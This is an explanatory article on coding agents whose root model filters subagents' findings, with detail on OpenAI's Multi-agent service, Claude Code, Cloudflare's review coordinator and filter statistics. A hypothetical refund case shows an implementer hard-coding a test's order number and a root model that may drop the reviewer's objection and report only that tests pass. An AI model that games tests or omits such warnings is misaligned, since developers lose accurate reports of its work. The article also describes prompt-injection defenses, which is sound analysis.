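# Coding agents in which a root model filters what subagents report to the user

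## What is a gatekeeper design, and why put one model between the user and the others?

In a gatekeeper design, the user talks to only one of several AI models, called the root model. The root model takes the request, hands pieces of the work to other model instances, called subagents, reads what they return and writes the answer. Some tools let the user open a subagent's log, but in ordinary use the root model alone controls which of the subagents' results the user reads and how they are worded.

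Most people encounter the design in a coding agent, a tool that writes and changes software. OpenAI made subagents generally available in its coding agent, Codex, on 16 March 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about such tools, wrote the same day that coding agents now widely supported the pattern.

### One loop, then several

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* adopts a short definition of agents in general, which is that they "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex. The program puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a directory.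 If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes a message, which usually reports finished work but can also ask the user a question.

Everything that passes through the loop accumulates in the model's context, which is the text it can read when it acts, made up of instructions, conversation, files and tool results. Each model has a limit on the size of this text, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Bolin points out that a single turn of the conversation can involve hundreds of tool calls, and these can fill the window.

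A subagent is another run of the same loop with its own context. In *Subagents*, Willison describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change how his website highlights the differences between two versions of a page. The root model first wrote a prompt telling a subagent to find the templates, Python code, JavaScript and styles that produce the current view. The subagent searched the repository and returned a summary that placed the central function at lines 139 to 202 of one file. The root model could then start editing with the summary in its context, but not the search that produced it.

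The root model gives the subagent its task and writes the report that the developer reads. It has a great deal of power over the subagent because a subagent normally starts without the conversation between the developer and the root model. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the root model passes on only the task prompt it writes, so that prompt has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision that matters. Companies and researchers also call the root model the orchestrator, supervisor, coordinator, manager, lead agent or main agent.

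### Three reasons for the arrangement

Developers of these tools most often say the design keeps the root model's context short, which matters because models tend to work less well as their context grows. In early 2026 Willison put the usual limit at around a million tokens and said benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, gives an invented example in which a project forbids keeping session tokens (the data that keeps a user logged in) in the browser's local storage. Midway through a session, someone asks how login works, and the agent loads a long security guide, searches the code, opens several files and reads a failing test log. Later, while adding a "remember me" checkbox, the agent writes the token to local storage. The rule is still in the transcript, under everything else. If a subagent had done the searching, it would have returned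 a two-line conclusion, and the rule would have stayed near the top.

*Subagents*, OpenAI's concept guide for Codex users, describes the same division of work, in which the main agent keeps to requirements, decisions and final outputs, and the subagents return summaries instead of raw logs. In a gatekeeper design, this division matters for more than speed or cost, because the root model's context may hold the only full copy of what the developer asked for, including later corrections.

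Another reason is that subagents can work in parallel. In October 2025, Willison (2025) had Claude Code document the templates of a web application, and the root model launched five subagents at once. They used between 55,400 and 116,100 tokens each, about 422,000 in all, and the slowest took 1 minute 55 seconds. Running them one after another would have taken more than eight minutes. The time saved is greatest for reading tasks. OpenAI advises more care when several agents edit code at the same time, since their changes can conflict.

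A gatekeeper also spares the user from having to reconcile several reports. Someone who sends six reviewers over the same code would otherwise get six lists that overlap and disagree about what is serious. OpenAI's set-up guide, also titled *Subagents*, gives an example with one subagent each for security, code quality, bugs, race conditions, unreliable tests and maintainability. Codex waits for all six and returns one consolidated response. Thoughtworks treats the human reviewer's attention as a scarce resource, like the model's context, because agents produce changes faster than anyone can read them, and past a certain size of change, reviewers approve without properly checking.

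Only the last reason, giving the user a single readable account, requires a model to leave things out, and so makes the root model a gatekeeper. A tool could keep contexts short and run work in parallel while still printing every subagent's report in full.

Delegation also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) advises against delegating small tasks, chains of steps in which each needs the full output of the one before, and parallel edits to the same file. It lists "a layer of indirection between the developer and the work" as one of the overheads.

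### The exchange of June 2025

Programmers began connecting model instances to one another soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some early frameworks assigned roles to the instances. The open-source project MetaGPT imitated a software company, with a product manager, an architect and engineers that passed documents along. Microsoft's AutoGen and OpenAI's Swarm were more general toolkits for building multi-agent systems.

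In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, published on 12 June 2025, Walden Yan (2025) argued that it was wrong to build agents this way. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, a root model is asked to build a clone of the game Flappy Bird and splits the work into a moving background with green pipes and a bird that goes up and down. One subagent misreads its part and produces a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other produces a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the two.

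Yan thinks that sending each subagent the original request as well would not be enough, because in a real product the request has grown over many turns and the root model has already looked at files before deciding how to split the work. Even subagents that share the whole history cannot see what the others are currently doing, so the bird and background may still clash in style. He draws two principles from this. The first is that agents should share full context, including the complete record of earlier actions. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, which lead to bad results when they conflict. He would rule out by default any design that breaks either principle. He recommends a single agent that works through the task in sequence, with another model to compress the history when the task is very long.

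Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) appeared a day later and described a working product that looked like what Yan had warned against. A lead agent plans the research, starts several subagents that search in parallel, and compiles the answer from what they return. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, and the single agent, using slow, sequential searches, failed to do it.

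That figure calls for caution because the evaluation is Anthropic's own and the two sides did not use the same number of tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so the multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic itself concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. Yan offers an example and his company's experience, but no measurements.

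The two positions were closer than the titles suggest. Anthropic was writing about research, where one subagent can look up one company's board without knowing what the others have found. Yan was writing about software, where the pieces have to fit together. Anthropic largely agreed with him about software. It wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time. Both also thought the difficulty was getting the right context from one agent to another. Yan approved of how Claude Code's subagents, at the time, usually answered questions and wrote no code. Yan (2026) later wrote in *Multi-Agents* that both posts had reached similar conclusions about where to start, namely with agents that only read.

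In its appendix, Anthropic also warned that information gets lost, as in a game of telephone, if subagents communicate everything through the root model, and suggested letting them save some kinds of output directly to files. By April 2026 Yan himself favoured a manager that splits the work, then "synthesizes and reports back", as long as only one agent writes the code.

### Delegating, filtering and questioning the task

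Both posts of June 2025 were mostly about delegation, meaning how to divide a job and describe the parts. Delegation is the best documented of the root model's tasks, and its failures are easy to recognise. An early version of Anthropic's lead agent sent out instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

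A finding is any item that a subagent reports, such as a suspected bug, a proposed change or an objection. When the subagents report back, the root model filters their findings, which means it keeps, merges, rewrites or drops them before the user sees them. The term can be confusing because Anthropic also describes its search subagents as "intelligent filters". Those subagents sift web pages for the lead agent, which is an earlier step and doesn't determine what the lead agent does with the results.

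Questioning the task is different from delegating or filtering. It means examining the specification, which is everything that defines what the work should achieve: the request, the issue text, the tests and the project's written rules. Pushback is when the root model questions, narrows or declines a request instead of carrying it out as given. The loop allows pushback, since a turn can end in a question to the user, but good delegation and filtering do not produce it. A root model can divide a job sensibly and select exactly the findings that help finish it without ever considering whether the job was the right one.

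Filtering can affect whether the root model asks the developer questions. Subagents occasionally report that the task itself is wrong, contradictory, impossible or unnecessary. The root model receives such a specification warning in the same list as remarks about the code, and at first treats it as one more item to keep or drop. But the warning may be the only evidence the root model ever gets that it should go back to the developer.

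### The refund test

Suppose an online shop keeps its refund policy in a text file next to its code. The policy lets customers return goods for a full refund within 30 days, and the function that calculates refunds follows it. But one test submits an order returned on day 45 and passes only if the function refunds the full price. The test fails, and a developer asks the coding agent to make it pass.

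The root model gives the job to an implementer, a subagent that writes code. The implementer takes a shortcut, adding a special case that makes the function return the full price for the order number used in the test. All the tests now pass.

Next the root model starts a reviewer. Anthropic recommends having an independent subagent check code before it is committed, partly to catch code fitted too closely to the tests. The reviewer starts with a clean context, which has no record of how the implementer arrived at the change. It reads the change and the surrounding files, including the policy, and returns six findings. Five are trivial: a vague variable name, a missing comment, a line that is too long, a number that should be a named constant, and a spelling mistake. The other is that the test requires a refund on day 45, although the written policy stops at day 30.

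The reviewer cannot tell which of the two is wrong. Whoever wrote the test may have mistyped a date, or the shop may have extended its returns period last week without anyone updating the policy file. Thoughtworks' rule of thumb for such conflicts is that the codebase outranks the documentation and a confirmed human decision outranks an agent's inference. The first half doesn't help here, because the test and the refund function are both code and they disagree. Under the second half, the decision belongs to the developer, who can make it in a minute if somebody mentions the conflict.

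The root model has to decide what the developer reads. If it forwards all six findings, the objection appears among remarks about variable names and spelling mistakes, where a hurried reader may well miss it. If it drops all six and reports that the test passes, the report is true and answers the request as worded. But the developer will probably believe that the shop refunds late returns, when the function still refuses every customer except the one in the test. Reporting only the objection would serve the developer best, but the root model would have to recognise that one of the reviewer's six remarks is about the request and not the code.

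## How does a subagent's result travel to the user?

A subagent's finding takes five steps to reach the user. The root model writes a task, the subagent works on it in its own context, the subagent sends its final message back to the root model, the root model writes an answer, and an application displays that answer. Every step loses some information, and the root model causes only some of those losses.

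OpenAI offers this arrangement to programmers as a service named Multi-agent, and its guide gives enough detail to trace the refund case through all five steps. Multi-agent is in beta and runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and some older models. When an application sends a request with the feature switched on, the root model, named `/root`, can create and direct subagents without the programmer writing code to coordinate them.

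### Writing the task

Say the shop's developer uses a coding tool built on Multi-agent. The implementer has added its special case, and `/root` now needs a reviewer. The service provides six actions for dealing with other agents:

- `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and gives it a first task.
- `send_message` leaves a message for an agent without starting a new turn.
- `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more work and sets it going again.
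- `wait_agent` pauses until another agent sends an update.
- `interrupt_agent` stops an agent's current turn but keeps its context.
- `list_agents` returns the tree of agents, their status and the last task message each one had.

OpenAI's servers carry out these actions. Subagents can use them too, so a reviewer can create a tester, named `/root/reviewer/tester`. By default, three subagents can be active at once, counting every level of the tree but not the root. OpenAI recommends three for most work, but the service sets no fixed limit on that number, on the total over a run or on the depth of the tree. Depth affects filtering because a subagent's final response goes to the agent that created it. The root model can consider the tester's findings only if the reviewer includes them in its summary.

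To create the reviewer, `/root` writes a task and chooses how much of the earlier conversation to send, from all of it to none. If it sends none, the reviewer knows the developer's wishes only as the root model phrased them. If the task is "check that this change makes the refund test pass", the reviewer will probably take the test as its standard and may never open the policy file. "Check this change against the shop's written rules" would lead it to open that file. The root model's wording of the task can therefore keep the reviewer from ever raising the objection.

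The application cannot check the wording of a subagent's task. In OpenAI's sample output, the record of a `spawn_agent` call shows the new subagent's name in readable form, but the task is encrypted.

### Doing the work and reporting back

The reviewer runs on the same model as `/root` and has the same tools. The files it reads and the ideas it abandons stay in its own context. The service compacts each agent's context separately as it fills up, replacing older material with a shorter version. As a result, the reviewer can lose an early finding before it writes its report.

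The reviewer then decides what to include in its final response, and its instructions influence that choice. OpenAI's Codex documentation includes a sample reviewer with the instruction to "avoid style-only comments unless they hide a real bug". Under that instruction, the refund reviewer would probably leave out the spelling mistake and the long line, so the root model would have less to sort. It is harder to predict whether the reviewer would include the objection. The sample reviewer is told to look for correctness and security problems, changes that break existing behaviour, and missing tests, but its instructions don't mention incorrect tests.

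In Multi-agent, the report reaches `/root` as text under a short header that gives the sender, the recipient and the message type, which is either an ordinary message or a final answer. There is no type for an objection to the task, so the reviewer has to object in prose and the root model has to recognise the objection.

### Two filters at the end

OpenAI adds instructions to every Multi-agent run, and the programmer cannot edit or remove them. The instructions cover the root model's name, how to create and message other agents, what incoming messages look like, and how many agents can be active at once. They leave out what to do with subagents' reports, so that guidance has to come from the programmer or the user.

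In the guide's first example, an application asks for three agents to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared codebase. One looks at correctness, one at security and one at missing tests. The prompt then asks the model to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings and return a prioritized review with file and line references. These instructions are sensible for bugs but suit specification warnings less well. A remark that the whole change is unnecessary has no line number. If two reviewers disagree because the request is ambiguous, reconciling their findings hides the ambiguity from the person who could resolve it.

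After `/root` writes its answer, the application's code selects what to display. The service returns a list of items, each labelled with the agent it belongs to. OpenAI's sample code keeps an item only if it is a message, comes from `/root` and is marked as a final answer. It discards the subagents' text, which is in the same list, and anything `/root` wrote before its final answer.

The root model's synthesis and the programmer's display code both filter what reaches the user. The model decides afresh each time what to pass on, while the display code is a few lines that a programmer could change in minutes to show the reviewer's text on the screen. A later example in the guide is less strict. As text arrives, the program writes the root model's words to standard output and the subagents' words to standard error, with the subagent's name in front. The Python version does this with two functions,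 `render_to_user` and `log_subagent_text`. Both outputs usually appear together on a developer's terminal, but in a finished product the subagents' text would more likely go to a log that no customer opens.

An application that keeps the whole list can recover a lot. It also runs any custom tools that the agents call, so if the reviewer opened the policy file with one, the application has a record of it. But messages between agents are encrypted, and OpenAI doesn't provide summaries of the models' reasoning when Multi-agent is on. A programmer could discover that `/root` left something the reviewer wrote about day 45 out of the final answer, but might still be unable to find out why.

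The guide has one example in which the root model does not depend entirely on its subagents. Two subagents each look up a project proposal, one estimated at six weeks and the other at eight. In the Python version, the programmer tells the root model to look up the first proposal itself before waiting for the reports, and to use the result to check the final comparison. This check would catch an error about the first proposal but not about the second.

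### Claude Code and Codex

Most users work in a finished tool whose maker has already written the display code. The table compares Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code with OpenAI's for Codex, as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Settings a subagent inherits | Usually the permission mode, the model and most tools | The sandbox policy (the limits on what it may touch), approval choices and, unless its definition differs, the model |
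| What comes back | Its final message | A result, which Codex combines with the others into one response |
| Reading a subagent's log | In a panel while it runs; through the `/tasks` command for 30 seconds after it succeeds; in files for 30 days by default | With the `/agent` command, which switches between active threads |
| Default limits | 20 at once, three layers deep | 6 open threads, one layer deep |

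According to Anthropic, a new subagent in Claude Code starts with the root model's task, its own system prompt, a snapshot of the repository's state, and the project's standing instructions, which developers keep in files named CLAUDE.md. Even if the user picks the subagent by typing its name, the user's message goes to the root model, which writes the task.

Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without most of the standing instructions, which keeps research fast and cheap. Anthropic reasons that most rules don't need to reach the subagent because the root model still has them when it reads the results. That works for rules about what to do with a result, but less well for warnings. If the refund policy were in the project's main CLAUDE.md and the root model sent Explore to find the refund function, Explore would not see the policy and would have no reason to report that the test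 contradicts it, so the root model would have to notice the contradiction itself.

One kind of subagent, a fork, does get a copy of the entire conversation so far. The copy contains everything the developer said, including corrections, but it also shows how the root model has been thinking about the job, so a fork lacks the clean context that makes a reviewer independent. Forks seem to exist in Codex too. The June documentation covers inherited settings but doesn't explain how much of the conversation a subagent receives. The description of an April code change, *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints* (jif-oai, 2026), which survives in a mirror of the Codex source, mentions forked subagents inheriting their parent's history. The change gives root models and subagents separate guidance and removes the root model's guidance from the copied history, so that a subagent doesn't start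 with instructions meant for its parent.

Claude Code returns only the subagent's final message to the root model. If the user has turned on auto mode, a classifier decides which actions to allow without asking the user. It also reviews the subagent's work and report before the root model gets the report. The root model can send a follow-up question to most subagents, because a resumed subagent keeps its full history, but not to Explore and Plan, which run once and then end.

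Anthropic says in its guide for programmers who build on Claude Code that the root model receives the subagent's final report "but may summarize it in its own response", so more detail can be lost at this step. A programmer who wants the user to see the subagent's exact words should ask for this in the prompt, though the program does not enforce the request. A later section covers how accurately root models rewrite reports when nobody asks for the exact words.

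Both tools keep logs that the user can open, so users can see what the root model leaves out. These logs are mainly useful to someone who already suspects a problem. The refund developer could find the objection word for word in the reviewer's log, but has no particular reason to look after reading the root model's report that the test passes.

Codex has an experimental feature in which the root model does not have to summarise the subagents' results. OpenAI describes it for large batches of similar tasks, such as reviewing every component of an application. The user supplies a table with one row per component, Codex starts one subagent per row, and each subagent must submit its result exactly once. Codex writes all the results into a new table. If a subagent stops without submitting a result, Codex marks its row with an error, so the user can see that a report is missing. However, the user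 has to read the new table, which may have hundreds of rows.

Subagents in both tools can ask the user directly for permission. When a subagent in Claude Code needs approval to run a command, the request appears in the user's main session with the subagent's name on it. Codex does the same and lets the user open the subagent's thread before answering. Claude Code also has a tool for asking the user questions, but Anthropic withholds it from every subagent except forks, which keep the tools of the conversation they came from. The refund reviewer could therefore ask the developer whether it may run a test, but not whether the test is right. Some proposed designs, covered in a later section, let subagents ask the user about the task.

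### When the transcript comes back whole

A system that returned everything to the root model would lose nothing on the way. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a tool that did this by accident. Garg, an engineer at Thoughtworks, was using Claude Code to restructure part of a .NET program. Three of his four subagents had finished and the fourth was still working when he stopped to examine the session, which had become hard to follow.

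The root model suggested checking on the subagents, and Garg agreed, expecting a line or two about their progress. Instead, the tool the root model used fetched a subagent's full transcript, including its intermediate reasoning and tool output, and added tens of thousands of tokens to the main conversation. A second status check did the same.

When Garg asked the root model to criticise its own delegation, it attributed more of the token use to these status checks than to the duplicated work of running four subagents. He doesn't treat that ranking as a finding, since he had no token counts for the individual calls and the model was assessing its own work. He does vouch that the transcripts entered the main conversation and that the token use was large and avoidable.

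Garg points out that a developer pays for tokens once, but a transcript in the root model's context stays there for every later turn. He thinks a bigger context window would only leave room for more irrelevant text. He believes subagents are mainly for keeping such text out of the root model's context, though he describes this as a belief, not a measurement. He did not test whether the root model's later work got worse, and his case is a single session with one developer.

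Still, it illustrates fairly well why the tools return only a subagent's final message. To fix the problem, Garg added a few lines to his standing instructions telling the root model not to poll background subagents when it can answer from what it already knows, and never to fetch a full transcript to answer a small question. OpenAI's `list_agents` serves the same purpose by returning a short status list. In Anthropic's current documentation, the root model reports that a subagent is still running if the user asks before it finishes.

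The remedy can also cause specification warnings to be lost. A reviewer may hesitate over the day-45 refund for several steps, decide that the developer must have a reason for it and leave it out of the report. The doubt then appears only in the transcript, so a root model that follows Garg's rules will not see it. Garg would probably accept that, because reading every transcript in case it contains a doubt would undo the separation that makes subagents worth having.

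Garg also found that guidance could be lost in the other direction, from the root model to its subagents. He had loaded files of coding and design guidance, which Claude Code calls skills, into the main conversation and assumed the subagents would follow them. They didn't, because a subagent doesn't inherit the skills active in its parent's session. He considered making the root model ask for his approval before it started any subagent, but dropped the idea because he expected to end up approving without reading. Instead, he has the root model state which skills matter for each task and point the subagent to the files.

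### Instructions and information

If the reviewer's objection does reach the root model, the model does not have to act on it. In these systems, the developer can instruct the root model and the root model can instruct a subagent, but a subagent's report is only information for the root model to consider.

In Multi-agent, `followup_task` can assign work to any agent except the root. Subagents can receive messages of the type "new task", but that type is not listed among those `/root` can receive. OpenAI nevertheless tells the root model and the subagents that all agents on the team are "equally intelligent and capable". They differ in their position on the team. The reviewer may be just as able as `/root` to judge the refund test, and may well have looked at the policy more closely.

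According to Anthropic, Claude Code puts a header on each subagent's report to tell the root model that any instructions or claims of approval inside it are the subagent's words and "carry no authority from you", meaning the user. This is mainly for security. A subagent may have read web pages or files that the user never checked, where an attacker can plant text that looks like an order. If the root model obeyed whatever appeared in a report, the attacker could steer it through the subagent.

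Claude Code also scans each report for text that imitates its own system messages or the start of a user's turn. It inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text, and sometimes adds a warning line at the top of the report. The scan never removes or rewords anything, so an honest objection cannot disappear at this step.

A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal instructions, including changes partway through a task. But a message from another agent doesn't count as the user's approval of a pending permission request, and it can't change a subagent's permission settings. For example, the root model can tell the implementer to rewrite the refund function, but it can't approve a blocked command on the developer's behalf.

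Under the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, a root model acts as an operator or user towards its subagents and should treat what they return as input to the conversation, not as instructions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec gave tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. If a subagent's report counts as tool output, the same rule applies to it.

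A subagent that objects can inform the root model but cannot stop it. This is mostly good, because a root model that halted whenever a subagent objected would be easy to sabotage and tiresome to use. A reviewing subagent might have misread the policy or opened an old copy, or someone might have edited the file to mislead any agent that reads it.

But a report that carries no authority can still be good evidence. The root model can easily confirm that the test and the policy conflict by opening two files and comparing 30 with 45, so it doesn't have to rely on the reviewer's word. The choice between them still belongs to the developer. The request to make the test pass doesn't settle it, because the developer may not have known about the conflict when making the request. If the root model confirms the conflict and then drops the objection, it puts the test ahead of the policy without telling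 the only person entitled to make that choice.

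## How does the root model tell good suggestions from bad ones?

OpenAI's built-in instructions for Multi-agent don't cover how the root model should sort its subagents' reports. Companies that run automated code review have had to be more explicit, because their systems comment on thousands of pull requests a week and engineers soon stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. In these systems, one or more models look for problems in a proposed change, and a later stage filters their comments before the engineer who wrote the change sees them.

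Between them, the published designs apply five tests to a finding, though the order and wording vary. An ordinary program can settle part of each test, and a model has to judge the rest.

| Test | A program can settle | A model has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a duplicate? | Whether two comments cite the same line or have similar wording | Whether they describe the same problem |
| Is it true of the code? | Whether the file, line and name exist | Whether the code behaves as the comment claims |
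| How severe is it? | Whether the team has switched off that category of finding | How much harm the problem would do here |
| Is it within the request? | Whether the cited line is part of the change | Whether the change affects code elsewhere |
| Is there evidence? | Whether a test fails | Whether the test checks the right thing |

### Applying the tests

Dividing the work produces duplicate comments, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk by Uber. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance's automated reviewer removes them. The reviewer converts each comment into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for comments that have similar meanings, and keeps one comment at random from each group of near matches. The random choice is harmless if the comments make the same point. But if one comment says the day-45 refund test is hard to read and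 another says it contradicts the policy, the reviewer may group them together and discard the one about the policy.

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the video company Kuaishou that treats repetition as evidence that a comment is sound. Several copies of the same reviewer read a change, and a "meta-reviewer" drops any comment that only one of them made. This makes sense for identical reviewers but would be a bad rule for specialists, since a security reviewer is there to find problems the others would miss.

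Using a single reviewer could avoid most duplicates. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of code quality, with one agent whose prompt combined all 18 of theirs. It also compared a single tool-using agent with a team of them. The single agents did about as well as the teams and sometimes better. However, the study used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had language models grade the review comments, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

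It is harder to check whether a finding is true of the code, because reviewing models sometimes invent problems. ByteDance's reviewer once advised a developer to remove the underscore from the variable name `basicInfoInstantHome`, which has no underscore. A program could have caught that by searching the name for the character. Most false findings are about what the code does, and the companies use a second model to check for those. Atlassian gives every comment to a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, which checks it against the change. Anthropic's Code Review product has a verification step that checks each candidate finding against the code's behaviour.

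A second model can only check suggestions against what is in its context. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that engineers who assessed Atlassian's reviewer found it could write incorrect or unhelpful comments when it lacked background information. A second model that lacks the same information may well approve those comments.

Many true findings are not worth reading. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), about a Google tool, gives the example of a missing full stop at the end of a code comment, which human reviewers often let pass. In ByteDance's survey of 137 users, 17 complained of correct but unnecessary comments and 15 of incorrect ones. The system at Kuaishou scores every comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how critical it is. It discards any comment that scores 4 or less on either of the first two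 and ranks the rest by the third.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, tells its security reviewer not to report problems in unchanged code that the change under review doesn't affect, while Anthropic keeps such findings and labels them "Pre-existing". Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the review of a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. The reviewer found an older bug nearby that silently wiped a cache of encryption keys on every sync. Cloudflare's rule might have excluded that finding, depending on how the reviewer understood "affect".

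The best evidence for a finding is usually something a program can run, such as a failing test. Without that, a team can still ask for more than the reviewer's opinion. Anthropic lets each project add a file of review instructions, and suggests a rule that any claim about behaviour must cite a file and line rather than be inferred from a name. A program can check that the cited line exists, but not that it supports the claim.

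The refund reviewer's objection easily meets the first two criteria, since no one else raised it and the test and the policy plainly disagree. It does less well on the others. Severity scales describe bugs, and this may not be one. Both files are outside the implementer's change, and every test passes, so there is no failing test to cite as evidence.

### Cloudflare's coordinator

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a root model that filters subagents' findings. When a Cloudflare engineer opens a pull request, the root model, which Cloudflare calls the coordinator, starts up to seven specialist reviewers. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for coding agents. The coordinator then reads their findings and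 posts one comment.

Much of the filtering happens before the coordinator sees anything. A program first removes files that rarely need review, such as lock files (lists of exact package versions) and most generated code. It keeps database migrations even when a tool has marked them as generated, because they can change how the company stores its data. Another program sorts changes by size and content:

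- Changes of up to ten lines get the coordinator and one general reviewer.
- Changes of up to a hundred lines get a few specialists.
- Larger changes, and any that touch security-sensitive files, get the full team.

The refund implementer's special case is a few lines in one file, so it would probably get the lightest review. Reviewers can reasonably use the size of a change to estimate how many coding mistakes it may contain, but size is a poor way to judge whether somebody asked for the wrong thing.

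Each specialist's prompt also lists what not to report. The security reviewer must leave out problems in unaffected code, theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions, suggestions to add more protection where the main defense is adequate, and suggestions to use a different library. Cloudflare found these exclusions more valuable than any other part of the prompts. Without them, it got a stream of speculative warnings that developers would learn to ignore.

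The specialists return their findings in a fixed format with one of three severities. "Critical" means that the problem will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit it. "Warning" means a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and "suggestion" means an improvement worth considering. The coordinator then goes through the findings in what Cloudflare calls a judge pass:

1. If two specialists report the same issue, it keeps one copy in the section where it fits best.
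2. It moves findings that are in the wrong section, such as a performance problem that the code quality reviewer noticed.
3. It drops speculative issues, nitpicks, false positives and findings that the project's conventions contradict. If it is unsure, it reads the source code to check.

The last step needs the most judgement, and Cloudflare reserves its most expensive models for the coordinator. In April 2026 these were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, while most specialists ran on cheaper models. The top models accounted for about 52% of the system's model costs, so coordinating and filtering the reviews cost roughly as much as producing the findings.

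The coordinator also decides whether to approve the change. It blocks any change with a critical finding or a risk to production. If several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, the system withdraws its earlier approval. Otherwise the coordinator approves the change, with comments if any are worth posting. Cloudflare deliberately leans towards approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't block it.

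When the developer pushes a new version, the coordinator gets its previous comment and the state of each discussion. It leaves out findings the developer has fixed and must repeat those that remain unfixed. If the developer has replied "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved. If the developer disagrees, the coordinator reads the reasons and either accepts them or argues back.

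Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests in 5,169 repositories. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98, and 99% cost under $4.45. Cloudflare counts 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review, and says it deliberately kept the number low.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the coordinator filters. Cloudflare doesn't say how many findings the coordinator dropped, or whether the 159,103 findings were counted before or after the judge pass. The total may also count some findings more than once, because the coordinator has to repeat unfixed findings in later reviews. Cloudflare's breakdown by specialist adds up to 145,207, nearly 14,000 short of the total. The rest may have come from the general reviewer that handles small changes, which has no row in the table.

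Cloudflare also says the security reviewer has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%. But in its table, 6,460 of the code quality reviewer's 74,898 findings are critical, which is 8.6%. Either the claim is a mistake or the code quality reviewer rates findings as critical more freely than Cloudflare intended, in which case the coordinator would have to correct many severity ratings.

Cloudflare is proudest of its override rate. Engineers can write "break glass" on a pull request to force an approval whatever the reviewers found, and they did so 288 times, on 0.6% of pull requests. This suggests that the system rarely obstructs engineers, but it is much weaker evidence that the findings are right, since most findings don't block anything and so don't need to be overridden. It would be fairer to compare overrides with the number of pull requests that the system blocked, which Cloudflare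 doesn't give. Engineers could also dismiss a finding they disliked more easily by replying "won't fix".

Cloudflare also acknowledges that its reviewers receive the change and the code around it, but no information about why a system was designed a certain way or whether a change takes the design in the right direction. A coordinator can't add that information by filtering. The AGENTS.md reviewer does check one part of the specification, the project's written rules. For example, it flags when a team switches testing tools without updating the instructions.

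### Other systems with published results

Uber, ByteDance, Kuaishou, Atlassian and Anthropic have also published figures for their filters. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) gives Uber's figures. Any company can buy Atlassian's and Anthropic's products.

Only ByteDance and Kuaishou give results both with and without a filtering stage.

| System | Main filter | Measure | With the filter | Without it |
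|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Roy Choudhary and colleagues | A second model scores confidence; a classifier suppresses unpopular categories | Comments rated useful; comments addressed | 75%; 65% | Not published |
| ByteDance, Sun and colleagues | A second model answers keep or drop | Precision; recall | 65.6%; 39.8% | 57.0%; 45.5% |
| Kuaishou, Lu and colleagues | A validator re-scores the merged comments | Key bugs caught; share of false alarms | 20.0%; 75.4% | 31.1%; 87.8% |
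| Atlassian | A model checks facts; a classifier predicts whether the author will change the code | Comments followed by a code change | 38.7% | Not published |
| Anthropic | A verification step checks the code's behaviour | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% | Not published |

The results in the table can't be ranked, because each company measures something different on its own code. The ByteDance and Kuaishou results are the most informative, since both teams tested against problems they already knew about and could count how many of them the filter removed.

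ByteDance tested the filter on 1,397 cases, 767 of which broke one of its coding rules. Precision is the share of shown findings that are good, and recall is the share of good findings that are shown. The filter raised precision by about nine points and lowered recall by about six, so it removed roughly one in eight of the real problems the first model had found. For code defects, the most serious of the large categories, recall fell from 43.7% to 33.8%, a loss of nearly a quarter. The filter changed nothing for performance problems. Sun and colleagues give slightly different precision figures in their running text, 54.5% and 67.1%, and don't explain the discrepancy.

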